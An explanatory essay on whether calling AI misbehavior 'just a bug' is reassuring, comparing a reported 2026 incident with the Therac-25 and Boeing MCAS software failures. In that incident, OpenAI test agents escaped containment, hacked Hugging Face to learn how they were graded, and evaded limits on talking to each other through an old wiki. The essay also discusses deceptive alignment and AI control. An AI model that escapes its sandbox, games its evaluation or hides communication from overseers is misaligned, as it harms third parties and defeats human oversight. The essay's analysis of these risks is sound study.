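# Deadly software failures and what calling AI misbehavior "just a bug" implies

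## What does it mean to call an AI's misbehavior "just a bug"?

A bug is a fault in software that makes it behave in a way its makers did not want. Almost every sizable program has bugs, and programmers fix them every day. Most bugs do no worse than annoy a user. So when an AI system does something its developer never wanted, a natural first reaction is that it has a bug, someone will fix it, and talk of machines slipping out of control is overblown. Other people see the same event as a warning. In the summer of 2026, a failed test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, drew both reactions.

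OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools instead of only answering questions. They can browse the web, run code and handle files, for example (The Straits Times, *Nvidia unveils safety product after rogue AI incidents*, 2026). *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that an agent broke out of the closed environment that separated the test from the internet, got online and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, a later account by two computer scientists (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), says that hundreds of agents were involved and that they broke in to get information on how the evaluation graded them.

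Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, did not see this as rebellion. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*; the agent did it by cheating. OpenAI sounded more worried. In September it disclosed more cases of models acting deceptively, six by the count in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). It added that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, the newsletter writer Sam (2026) argued that either the companies' security and testing were slapdash or their models are about to escape their control. Oddly, the companies lean toward the more alarming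 explanation, and Sam notes that cynics take their admissions for publicity stunts.

### The terms

The word "bug" covers two kinds of fault. One is a **coding error**, in which a program does not do what its specification, the document that states what it must do, requires. For example, a bank's specification for a program that pays invoices might require a manager's approval for any payment above $10,000. If a programmer types one zero too many, the program will require approval only for payments above $100,000.

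A program can also follow its specification exactly and still pay a fraudster who sends it forty invoices for $9,900 each. This fault is a **requirements flaw**, which means the program does what its specification says, but the specification is wrong for the situation or doesn't cover it. Both faults are bugs because the bank didn't want to pay in either case.

How much money leaves the account depends on the program's **authority**, meaning what it can make happen before a person or another device can stop it. A program that drafts payments for a clerk to check and send has very little authority, while one that sends the money immediately has authority over the account's whole balance. The bank can limit that authority with an **interlock**, a device or circuit, independent of the main software, that blocks a dangerous action. Here it would be a separate machine that blocks payments beyond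 a fixed daily total, regardless of the payment program's commands. The interlock doesn't fix the bug, but it limits how much money the bug can move.

**Severity** is how bad the worst credible result of a failure is, regardless of how often the failure happens. Counting failures would rank a program that prints the wrong date on every receipt as worse than one that empties an account once in ten years, even though the second failure is more severe.

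**Autonomy** is how far an AI system acts without asking for a person's approval. It helps determine authority, but the two don't always match. An agent that never asks permission but can edit only a single text file has a lot of autonomy and hardly any authority. An agent that needs approval for every step may still have great authority in practice if the person approving the requests has stopped reading them.

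That leaves **misalignment**, which means an AI system acting against what its developer or user intends. Narayanan and Kapoor define it more precisely in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In their account, misalignment differs from misuse in that nobody means harm. The system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command did not match what people intended, because it is hard to specify an objective completely and correctly.

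Compared with the forty invoices, that looks very much like a requirements flaw. By the definition at the top of this section, misaligned behavior is a bug, since nobody who made the system wanted it. Woodward meant to calm people down by saying that the agent was asked to do something and did it, but his remark is also a fair description of misalignment in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. OpenAI set its agents a benchmark, and knowing how it is graded is a way to score well, but OpenAI did not want them to get that knowledge by breaking into another company. The barrier that should have contained the agents also failed, which was a second fault. People who argue over whether the incident was "really" a security failure or "really" an alignment failure are often each looking at only one of these faults.

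### Who holds the bug reading

People who take this position in public usually call the misbehavior an "engineering problem". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was asked on CNBC on September 28, 2026, about agents that escape containment. He said he believed this was an engineering problem and added, "If it's not an engineering problem, it's not solvable," according to Anadolu Agency's *Nvidia CEO hopes rogue AI is 'engineering problem,' otherwise 'not solvable'*. On the same day, Nvidia launched a platform that restricts which files, networks and computer systems an agent can reach, something close to an interlock. Nvidia said the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face breach, according to The Straits Times.

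This argument is weak. If a problem would be hopeless unless it were an engineering problem, that is a reason to wish it were one, but not evidence that it is. Huang also said that some of the brightest engineers in the world think the problem is solvable. That is some evidence, though Nvidia sells both the chips and the containment. Huang was calm about whether people can fix the fault, but he did not call the incidents harmless. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in October he described the technology as "completely in our control" and also said that society should not tolerate AI cyber incidents.

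Narayanan and Kapoor develop this position in far more detail. Their normal-technology view holds that AI is a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay bases its discussion of misalignment on how organizations adopt technology. A system has to perform reliably where less is at stake long before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it takes the order literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners will shut it down and redesign it. They argue that a system with that kind of flaw would therefore never be put in charge of anything important.

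A system might pass early tests by behaving well only while someone is testing it, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that leading models already show some deception, but they classify it as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argue that developers already look for deception in safety evaluations, that better AI also improves detection, and that defenders can examine the inside of a model, which an employer can't do with a dishonest employee.

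They also put the main defenses outside the model, or "downstream" of it. They first made this argument about misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or phishing (tricking the reader into giving up a password). Training the model to refuse therefore does little to prevent phishing, while email filters, browser warnings and staff training do more. In their view, these outside defenses, together with financial controls and safety regulation, will also hold back a misaligned system. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle it.

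Kapoor made a similar argument in April 2026, a week after Anthropic, another leading AI developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it. The model had found a 27-year-old security hole in the operating system OpenBSD. On the podcast *AI Summer*, with Timothy B. Lee, Kapoor compared the model to fuzzing tools, which feed a program many odd inputs until something breaks. Those tools caused similar alarm decades ago but helped defenders more than attackers.

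Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the break-in at Hugging Face with a 13,000-word essay in September, calling the incidents "primarily a security story". They write that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately and that known methods of AI control, their term for security measures against one's own AI agents, would have prevented the breach. They expect an extra dollar to do more good in control than in alignment research. But they reject the view, common among security professionals, that companies need only apply the precautions of the last thirty years. They argue that controlling agents remains an unsolved problem, and that control will keep pace with agents' abilities only if companies invest in it. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. The essay therefore doesn't support citing them for the opinion that AI misbehavior is no big deal.

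They also acknowledge that in 2025 they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and evaluating a model, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The second admission somewhat weakens their 2025 argument, which relied on organizations behaving sensibly before they extend a system's access. In another 2026 essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they oppose emergency-style restrictions but criticize governments for being reluctant to invest in resilience, which suggests they don't consider the technology harmless.

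The people who argue most carefully that AI misbehavior is a bug do not claim that bugs are harmless. Similarly, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) dismisses the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism and reports in the same headline that increasingly worried researchers want a slowdown. Listeners tend to add the conclusion that there is no need to worry.

### The reply

The best-known reply to the 2025 essay is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a Californian research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents outdo people at virtually every task within two years, according to the summary in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025). The group agrees that control matters and can gain time, but thinks it is best suited to the early stages, while AI is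 close to human level. It expects that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself and the comparison with email filters will no longer apply.

The group borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and not-Mossad. A good password is enough against not-Mossad, but nothing works against Mossad. The underlying point is that ordinary security assumes that some of your software is certainly not plotting against you, that an attacker will spend only so much effort on you in particular, and that the legal order will survive the attack. Spy agencies can't make the first assumption about their own staff, so besides locking the doors, they try to make sure that the people inside aren't working for the other side. The group's own strategy is alignment, which it describes as trying to "avoid having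 Mossad want to kill us in the first place".

The paper also responds to the paperclip robot example, arguing that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI is adopted, even though careful institutions may well try a system on small tasks first. Its example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. X took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts.

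The group argues that "speculative" risk is not a coherent category. Narayanan and Kapoor had given nuclear war as an example of a risk that is not speculative, yet on the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. Great uncertainty is also a poor reason to act as if safety were certain. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by another critic, likewise argues that the uncertainty about AI is more like that about nuclear war than that about an asteroid whose path astronomers can measure again.

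Much of this reply depends on AI becoming far more capable than it was in 2025. AI Futures Project acknowledges that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed unintelligent and passive. The events of 2026 don't settle the matter. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the escaped agents were bad at covering their tracks and that the public learned of such behavior while it was still far from doing serious harm, as one would expect if trouble arrives gradually. But they also report that some OpenAI agents got around restrictions on communicating with each other by using an old wiki site, and no payment program has ever evaded its auditors in that way.

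### Four claims in one word

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest, and part of the quarrel comes from how much the word "bug" carries when someone uses it to reassure. It can stand for any of four claims:

1. The harm is small.
2. Testing will find the fault.
3. The makers can repair the fault in time.
4. The fault does not work against its own repair.

A person can accept some of these claims and deny others. Huang is sure that engineers can repair the fault but does not regard the harm as tolerable. Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip robot example supports the claims about testing and timely repair, because the robot's flaw shows up early and its owners shut it down. The Mossad comparison challenges the last claim, that the fault is passive. The bank's program does not resist when a programmer corrects the extra zero, and it does not behave better on days when auditors visit.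 Deceptive alignment would be a fault that made an AI behave better when it was being checked. Testing, repair and passivity each need separate evidence before anyone can rely on them in AI agents.

Calling misbehavior a bug implies nothing about how much harm it does. The word means that what the software did differs from what its makers wanted, and the size of that difference doesn't indicate the size of the damage. A misplaced decimal point can spoil a score in a video game or multiply a dose by ten in a hospital. The faults in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, and in MCAS, a flight-control function of the Boeing 737 MAX, were bugs by anyone's definition, and they killed people.

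An AI agent that can run code and reach other people's servers should be compared with software of similar authority, where a bug is less likely to be trivial. There is a decent argument that someone who knows only that a fault is a bug should bet on a trivial one, since most bugs are trivial. But that is true of software as a whole, and the great majority of bugs are in programs that can't do much, such as web pages, spreadsheets and games. Because the harm a fault can do depends on what surrounds it, safety engineers have long studied the surroundings too. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies one of their methods to AI, modeling people, organizations and machines together as a structure of controls instead of looking for the one broken part.

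Calling an AI "misaligned" or "rogue" doesn't establish how serious the problem is either. A chatbot that insults a customer is misaligned, but the damage is an annoyed customer. Kapoor and Narayanan rightly criticize the AI safety community for treating rogue agents as inherently catastrophic. "Rogue" and "just a bug" are both poor guides to severity because neither label describes what the system was able to reach. If OpenAI's test environment had offered no way out to the internet, the same agents with the same fault would have produced, at worst, a worthless test score.

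## How did the Therac-25's software kill patients?

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that relied almost entirely on software to keep software faults from hurting patients. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian state-owned company, brought it to market in late 1982. Clinics installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation.

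In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, depositions and American and Canadian regulators' files. Nancy Leveson is an expert on software safety, and Clark Turner was a lawyer as well as her doctoral student. They learned a good deal about the accidents but very little about how AECL had written the software.

### Two kinds of beam and one turntable

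The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that speeds up electrons and sends them out in a narrow beam. The beam's energy, measured in millions of electron volts (MeV), determines how deep in the body the radiation delivers most of its dose. Its current, the number of electrons that arrive each second, determines how quickly the dose builds up.

For tumors near the surface, the machine aimed its electron beam directly at the patient. This electron mode used a low current, and scanning magnets spread the beam over the treatment area until it was weak enough to be safe. For deeper tumors, the machine used an X-ray mode, in which the electrons struck a target that gave off X-rays. A cone-shaped filter called the flattener then made the X-rays even across the field. The flattener absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much current as electron mode to deliver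 a useful dose.

A rotating turntable carried the equipment for both modes and moved the right set into the path of the beam. It also had a third position, "field light", with a mirror and an ordinary lamp that let the operator see where the beam would fall. The machine was not meant to produce a beam in that position, so it had nothing there to weaken one and no ion chamber to measure the dose.

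If the machine produces the current for X-rays while the turntable is in either of the other two positions, no target or flattener is in the way, and an extremely strong, concentrated electron beam hits the patient. Leveson and Turner call this the basic hazard of dual-mode machines. Manufacturers traditionally guarded against it with electromechanical interlocks, which kept the beam off unless the turntable was in the correct position.

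AECL's previous dual-mode machine, the Therac-20, had such interlocks. AECL had built it with a French company, CGR, by adding a computer to an accelerator that clinics had already used without one. The computer made the machine more convenient, but the hardware could operate and protect patients without it. The Therac-20 also had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam's scanning.

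AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer. The software moved the turntable, checked its position through three small switches, and turned the beam on and off. Since the computer could do the checking, AECL decided not to duplicate all the old hardware safeguards. The machine still had some interlocks that cut the power when hardware failed, but it relied on software to make sure the turntable was in the right position. Leveson and Turner write that companies were increasingly making this choice, either to save money or because they trusted software more than hardware. Some users trusted the software less. A clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock to check the current from the electron gun, and AECL called it redundant.

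One person wrote the software over several years in assembly language, the processor's own elementary instructions. He started from the code of an older machine, the Therac-6, and AECL also borrowed routines from the Therac-20. The program ran several tasks side by side, such as handling the keyboard and preparing the treatment. The tasks communicated through shared variables, and very little prevented one task from changing a value after another had acted on the old one. Programmers call the resulting faults race conditions because the outcome depends on which task acts first. Both of the software errors that investigators identified were race conditions.

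### The six overdoses

Doctors at the time measured absorbed radiation in rads. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. The same dose to a small area is less likely to kill, depending on the tissue it hits. The table gives the dose estimates that Leveson and Turner collected.

| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
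|---|---|---|
| June 3, 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | A 61-year-old woman lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
| July 26, 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | A 40-year-old woman suffered severe damage to her hip and died of cancer in November |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | No figure, but much lower than at Yakima in 1987 | A woman developed a chronic skin ulcer, needed skin grafts and survived with minor disability |
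| March 21, 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | A man became paralyzed in both legs and one arm and died five months later |
| April 11, 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 when AECL reproduced the error | A man fell into a coma and died three weeks later |
| January 17, 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | A man with terminal cancer died in April |

The dose figures are rough. Clinics that simulated the faults got very different doses because the software set the initial pulse rate differently on different machines. But there is no doubt that the overdoses were very large and that patients were burned.

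Four of the six patients died within about five months, which may be why popular accounts put the death toll at four. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015), for example, attributes four deaths and two lifelong injuries to the machine. The medical evidence supports a lower number. The overdoses killed both men at Tyler beyond dispute and almost certainly hastened the death of the man at Yakima. He was already dying of cancer, but he died of complications related to his overdose, and his family's lawsuit alleged that the radiation had made him die sooner. The woman at Hamilton died of her cancer, according to the autopsy, though she would have needed a total hip replacement because of the radiation had she lived.

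Nobody has established which fault caused the first three accidents. The clinics and AECL did not recognize them as software failures at the time, and the machine kept no record of its internal state for investigators to examine later.

### Tyler: a correction made too quickly

Most of the technical knowledge about the Therac-25 accidents comes from the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, which had treated more than 500 patients on the machine before the first accident there. On March 21, 1986, a man came in for his ninth treatment after surgeons had removed a tumor from his back. His prescription was 180 rads in electron mode. The operator positioned him face down, left the shielded room and sat down at the terminal outside.

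The operator was experienced and typed fast. She entered "x", for X-ray, as the mode when she meant "e", for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter and pressed Return several times to keep the other values. The screen listed the parameters as "verified" and the beam as ready. She pressed "B" to turn the beam on.

What happened inside the program took several steps:

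1. When the operator first reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, the keyboard task set a flag to mark data entry as complete. It had stored the mode and energy in a variable two bytes long.
2. The data-entry routine read one of those bytes, looked up the beam settings that belonged to X-ray mode and sent them to the hardware.
3. The same routine then started setting the bending magnets, which steer the beam. This took about 8 seconds, and the program passed the time in a delay routine that ran once for each of several magnets.
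4. The delay routine was also the place where the program checked for edits. But it made that check only while a particular flag was set, and it cleared the flag at the end of its first run. During all the later runs, it ignored edits.
5. In that interval the operator went back, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line. The screen and the shared variable now both held the correction. Another task read the variable's second byte and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
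6. Once the magnets were ready, the data-entry routine looked at the flag for completed data entry. The flag recorded only that the cursor had been on the command line at some point, so the program moved on to the next phase and never looked up the beam settings again.

The turntable was therefore in position for electrons while the beam settings were still those for X-rays. Lecture notes from NYU describe this combination, high current with the scanning magnets in place of the flattener, as a disaster for the patient. The software apparently did not check that the turntable position matched the beam settings. Leveson and Turner took this explanation from AECL's account to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They say that it leaves some questions unanswered, but the main sequence of events fits what people later reproduced on the machine.

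Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, or roughly 90 to 140 times the prescription, delivered in less than a second to a spot about a centimeter across. The Therac-25's mechanism for shutting off the beam when the radiation was too strong was part of the software, and it required three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. The shutoff worked as AECL had designed it but came too late, so the software could deliver a fatal dose.

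The operator did not know that anything serious had happened. The machine had stopped, and her screen showed the message "Malfunction 54". The clinic's only documentation of the message was a sheet attached to the machine, which described it as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that the message meant the dose had been either too high or too low. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 book on software safety, AECL had expected such messages to be useful only inside the company during development.

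The dose display made matters worse by showing that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. Computing Cases' *System Safety*, part of a set of teaching materials on the accidents, explains that each ion chamber could measure only the range of intensities expected in its own mode. The concentrated beam saturated the chamber, causing it to give a low reading.

The screen also classified the stop as a "treatment pause", which was less serious than a "treatment suspend". A suspend forced the operator to reset the machine. After a pause, she could press "P", for proceed, and continue with the same settings, up to five times in a row. Operators did this routinely. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 malfunctions involving low dose rates on some days. The Tyler operator pressed "P". She had been told in training that the machine had so many safety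 mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

The first burst felt to the patient like an electric shock, or hot coffee on his back. He had been treated eight times before and knew that this was wrong, and he was getting up to get help when the second burst hit him. The video display was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken, so the operator didn't know anything was wrong with him until he pounded on the door. A doctor suspected an electric shock. The clinic checked the machine's calibration, found it normal and treated other patients with it for the rest of the day.

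Two AECL engineers spent the following day trying to reproduce Malfunction 54 and failed. An independent firm looked for an electrical fault and found none. The clinic put the machine back into use on April 7. Four days later, the same operator made the same slip and corrected it just as quickly while preparing to treat a man with skin cancer on his face. This time the intercom was working, and she heard the machine make a loud noise and the patient moan.

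The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly which keys she had pressed, until the message came up again. The error depended on typing speed, and Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. His instructions survive as Computing Cases' *How to Produce a Malfunction 54*. They begin with setting up the room for an electron treatment and then entering "X" at the console. An AECL engineer called the next day to say he couldn't reproduce the fault, but he succeeded after Hager told him to type faster.

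A change AECL had made helped make this speed possible. Operators originally had to type the treatment data at the console even though they had already set much of it by hand in the treatment room. They complained that this took too long, so AECL let them copy the values by pressing Return. An operator could then complete the whole screen in seconds. She had done nothing AECL had told her not to do, and her skill at the job made her more likely to trigger the fault.

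Leveson and Turner class these faults as coding errors and remark that this makes the Therac-25 unusual, since most computer-related accidents come from flaws in the requirements. The label fits the missed edit well enough, because nobody would specify a program that shows one treatment on the screen and delivers another. It is a little harder to apply strictly, because AECL seems to have written hardly any software specification to compare the code against. Some of the other failures at Tyler look more like requirements flaws. AECL intended the "P" key to let an operator resume after a dose error, and it also intended the slow shutoff, so a flawless programmer working from the same ideas about the machine would have included both.

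### Yakima: a counter that returned to zero

The last accident involved a different error in another part of the program. On January 17, 1987, a man at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital was to receive 86 rads in total. Two small exposures to make films accounted for seven of these and went as planned. The operator then went into the room and turned the turntable to the field-light position to check how the patient was lying. To return it to the treatment position, he had to give a "set" command. He did so, either with a button on the hand control or at the console (it isn't clear which), and then turned on the beam.

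The turntable was still at field light. The software had a check that should have caught this. While the machine was preparing for treatment, a routine ran several hundred times in a loop, waiting for everything to be ready. On each pass it added one to a variable named Class3. Another task checked the turntable's position and blocked the treatment if it was wrong, but the program skipped this check whenever Class3 was zero.

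Class3 was a single byte, which can hold no number above 255. When the program added one to 255, the value went back to zero. So the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. If the operator gave the "set" command at that moment, the program detected no fault and went ahead.

The machine turned on its full 25-MeV beam with no target in place and no scanning to spread it. A steel mirror scattered part of the beam, and the rest went into the patient's chest. The console showed no dose, as would be expected with no ion chamber in the field-light position. After five or six seconds the machine paused, the operator pressed "P", and the beam came on again. AECL estimated that each exposure delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads.

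AECL's engineers tested the machine and found nothing wrong. They spent a week on the hardware before they turned to the software and found the counter error that had given a patient about a hundred times his prescribed dose. They fixed it with a small change that set Class3 to a fixed nonzero number on each pass instead of adding one to it.

An FDA official thought that the same fault had probably caused the Hamilton overdose in 1985. The console had shown "no dose" there too, and the operator had repeatedly pressed "P". AECL had blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position, although its engineers could neither reproduce the failure nor find anything wrong with the switch. The similarity between the two accidents is good evidence for a software error at Hamilton, but it doesn't prove that the error was the same one.

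### The same error on the Therac-20

After the accidents at Tyler, people who used the older Therac-20 wondered whether their machines had the same problem. One of them, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's Joint Center for Radiation Therapy, couldn't produce the error at first. But the center used its Therac-20 to train students, and Borger had noticed that whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers up to three times a week. Then the trouble would disappear for months. This had been happening ever since the center acquired the machine.

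Borger worked out that beginners make many kinds of mistakes at the console and correct them in what he called "creative" ways. By experimenting, he found that certain sequences of edits coincided with the blown fuses. The cause was the same error that had killed the two men at Tyler. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the scanning of the beam and kept the beam from turning on when the setup was wrong. Leveson and Turner describe the error on that machine as "just a nuisance".

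The same programming error was present in two machines of the same type, and people triggered it in both by editing the prescription. In one machine, hardware that did not depend on the software kept the error from affecting the beam, and the result was a blown fuse. In the other, the Therac-25, AECL had left that protection to the software, and two patients died. No one could have told from the faulty code alone whether the error would be a nuisance or lethal.

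The Therac-20 and Therac-25 differed in more than their interlocks, however, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. The Therac-25 reached a higher energy and used a new method of acceleration, and AECL had developed its program separately from the Therac-20's, though from a common base. The operators also differed, with students using the Therac-20 in Chicago and a practiced operator using the Therac-25 in Tyler. Nobody disconnected the Therac-20's interlock circuits to measure what its beam would have done to a patient without them, and the harm might have been less than at Tyler.

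These gaps limit how precisely we can compare the harm, but I don't expect them to overturn the main finding. The fuses blew because the protective circuits worked, which is direct evidence of what stopped the beam.

More importantly, the comparison covers only the editing error, so it doesn't establish that the Therac-20's hardware would have prevented the other accidents, three of which have no known cause. An interlock is also useful only if it monitors the right thing, acts fast enough and keeps working when the software is wrong. The Therac-25's interlocks against hardware failure didn't protect the patients at Tyler, and its software shutoff reacted after the harm was done.

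Because the Therac-20's circuits turned the error into blown fuses, nobody had a strong reason to trace it to the software. Routines borrowed from a machine with no record of injuries must have looked safe. AECL's quality assurance manager did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines until the shared error came to light. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after thirty years, Leveson (2017) takes the two machines as proof that the safety of software depends on where people use it. Two machines are limited evidence for a general claim, but the claim is hard to dispute for this error.

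In one sense the bug killed both men at Tyler, because without the coding error they would have survived their treatment. But the overdoses needed both the error and the missing protection, and removing either one would have prevented them. An independent circuit that cuts off a dangerous beam protects against more faults than a correction to the code does, because it works even when nobody knows which line is wrong. The correction to the editing routine fixed only a fault that two fatal overdoses had already exposed, and it could not have repaired the counter that failed at Yakima.

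AECL added such a circuit, along with an independent sensor for the turntable's position, only after the sixth accident and under pressure from regulators and users. Its earlier estimates of the machine's safety had given it little reason to hurry.

Leveson and Turner warn against trying to make a system safe by concentrating on particular software bugs. Fixing each flaw as it turned up did not make the Therac-25 safe, and they expect that in any complex program "there will always be another bug". Six accidents with one badly documented program can't establish that for all software. But their argument requires only the weaker claim that nobody could rule out another fatal error after the Tyler accidents, and the program did contain one.

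They also reject "software error" as an explanation of the deaths. If that were the whole cause, the only ways to prevent a repetition would be to write perfect software, which they consider impossible, or to keep computers out of dangerous machines, which they consider too pessimistic. Engineers already assume that any single hardware component may fail, and design the machine so that one failure can't kill anyone. They want engineers to treat software the same way, however well it seems to work.

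## How did MCAS bring down two airliners?

MCAS, the flight-control function that pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, mostly did what Boeing had specified. That makes it a harder case than the Therac-25, in which investigators found errors that nobody would have specified. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both crashes, a sensor on the side of the nose gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly acted on it.

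### What MCAS was for

In 2011, to compete with a new fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to modify its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so the larger new engines would not fit where the old ones had been. Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which changed how the plane behaved when its nose was high.

A plane's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wings lose lift and the plane stalls. On the MAX, the new engines and their casings tended to push the nose up further when the angle was already high. In one tight turn that every new airliner must perform for certification, pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled it back. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, requires a smooth feel. Boeing considered adding small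 metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer that moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise or lower the nose with the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged flap at the back of the stabilizer. They move the stabilizer itself to "trim" the plane, or balance it so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. If the stabilizer moves far enough, it can overpower the elevator, and pulling on the column no longer brings the nose up.

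That danger might have come to light earlier if the FAA's specialists had known the details of MCAS, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities carried out the review. They considered it new to use the stabilizer to change how the column feels, and thought this use should have been analyzed separately.

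The plane's need for MCAS was modest by comparison, at least at high speed. During the review, Boeing switched off the larger trim system that included MCAS and flew the tight turns at up to about twice the force of gravity, and the plane showed no unsafe behavior. Boeing's safety requirements classed the loss of MCAS as "minor". An early design had a cockpit light to show that MCAS had failed to activate, but Boeing later dropped it. The dangerous failure was MCAS activating when nothing was wrong with the plane's attitude.

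### How one activation led to the next

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. The function could act only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. (Flaps are the panels that extend from the wings for takeoff and landing.) The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the logic of the version that airlines received. With a sensor stuck at a high reading, it worked like this:

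1. The computer compared the sensor's reading with a threshold that depended on the plane's speed. The false reading was above it.
2. MCAS moved the stabilizer in the nose-down direction at 0.27 degrees per second. It could move it by up to 2.5 degrees, which took a little over nine seconds.
3. In normal use, the nose would drop, the reading would fall below the threshold, and MCAS would return the stabilizer to where it had been. A stuck sensor kept the reading high, so the stabilizer stayed where it was.
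4. The pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel. This stopped MCAS and moved the stabilizer back toward its old position.
5. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, the reading was still too high, and MCAS moved the stabilizer down again.

The pilot's correction therefore also allowed MCAS to start again. A pilot who fully reversed every movement could keep flying like this for some time, but one who reversed only 2 of the 2.5 degrees would leave the stabilizer another half a degree out of position each time. After five rounds it would be off by 2.5 degrees, the same as after one full activation with no correction.

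The pilots could break the loop with two cutout switches between their seats, which disconnected the electric motor from the stabilizer. They then had to trim the plane by turning a wheel by hand. The switches were independent of MCAS and could block it, as an interlock would, but only after a pilot had worked out what was happening and decided to use them.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed maneuvers that are rare on passenger flights. This version had much less control over the stabilizer than the later one and could move it by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only when the plane had both a high angle of attack and a high G-force, which presses people into their seats in a tight turn.

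Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly when it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the plane, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. Air pushes less hard on the tail of a slow plane, so the stabilizer has to move further for the same effect. A plane can also approach a stall slowly in straight flight without any unusual G-force, and the NTSB's list of conditions for activating the delivered version no longer includes a G-force requirement. One false reading from a broken angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate the delivered version during an ordinary climb, when the original version would probably have stayed inactive.

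Christopher Hart, who chaired the technical review, described this in the accompanying letter as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". The review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans, or some of the safety documents it gave the FAA, to describe the low-speed expansion.

Boeing reassessed the hazard after the redesign. Its earlier analysis had classed an unwanted activation up to the function's full limit, in normal flight, as "major", the second-lowest of four classes, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A "major" failure reduces control of the plane or adds to the crew's work. Pilots tried the new version in a motion simulator, and Boeing left the class unchanged. But the repeated test had the same gap as the first. Boeing made the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, without simulating the broken sensor that might be the cause.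 The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop, but they had none of the alarms that a broken sensor also sets off.

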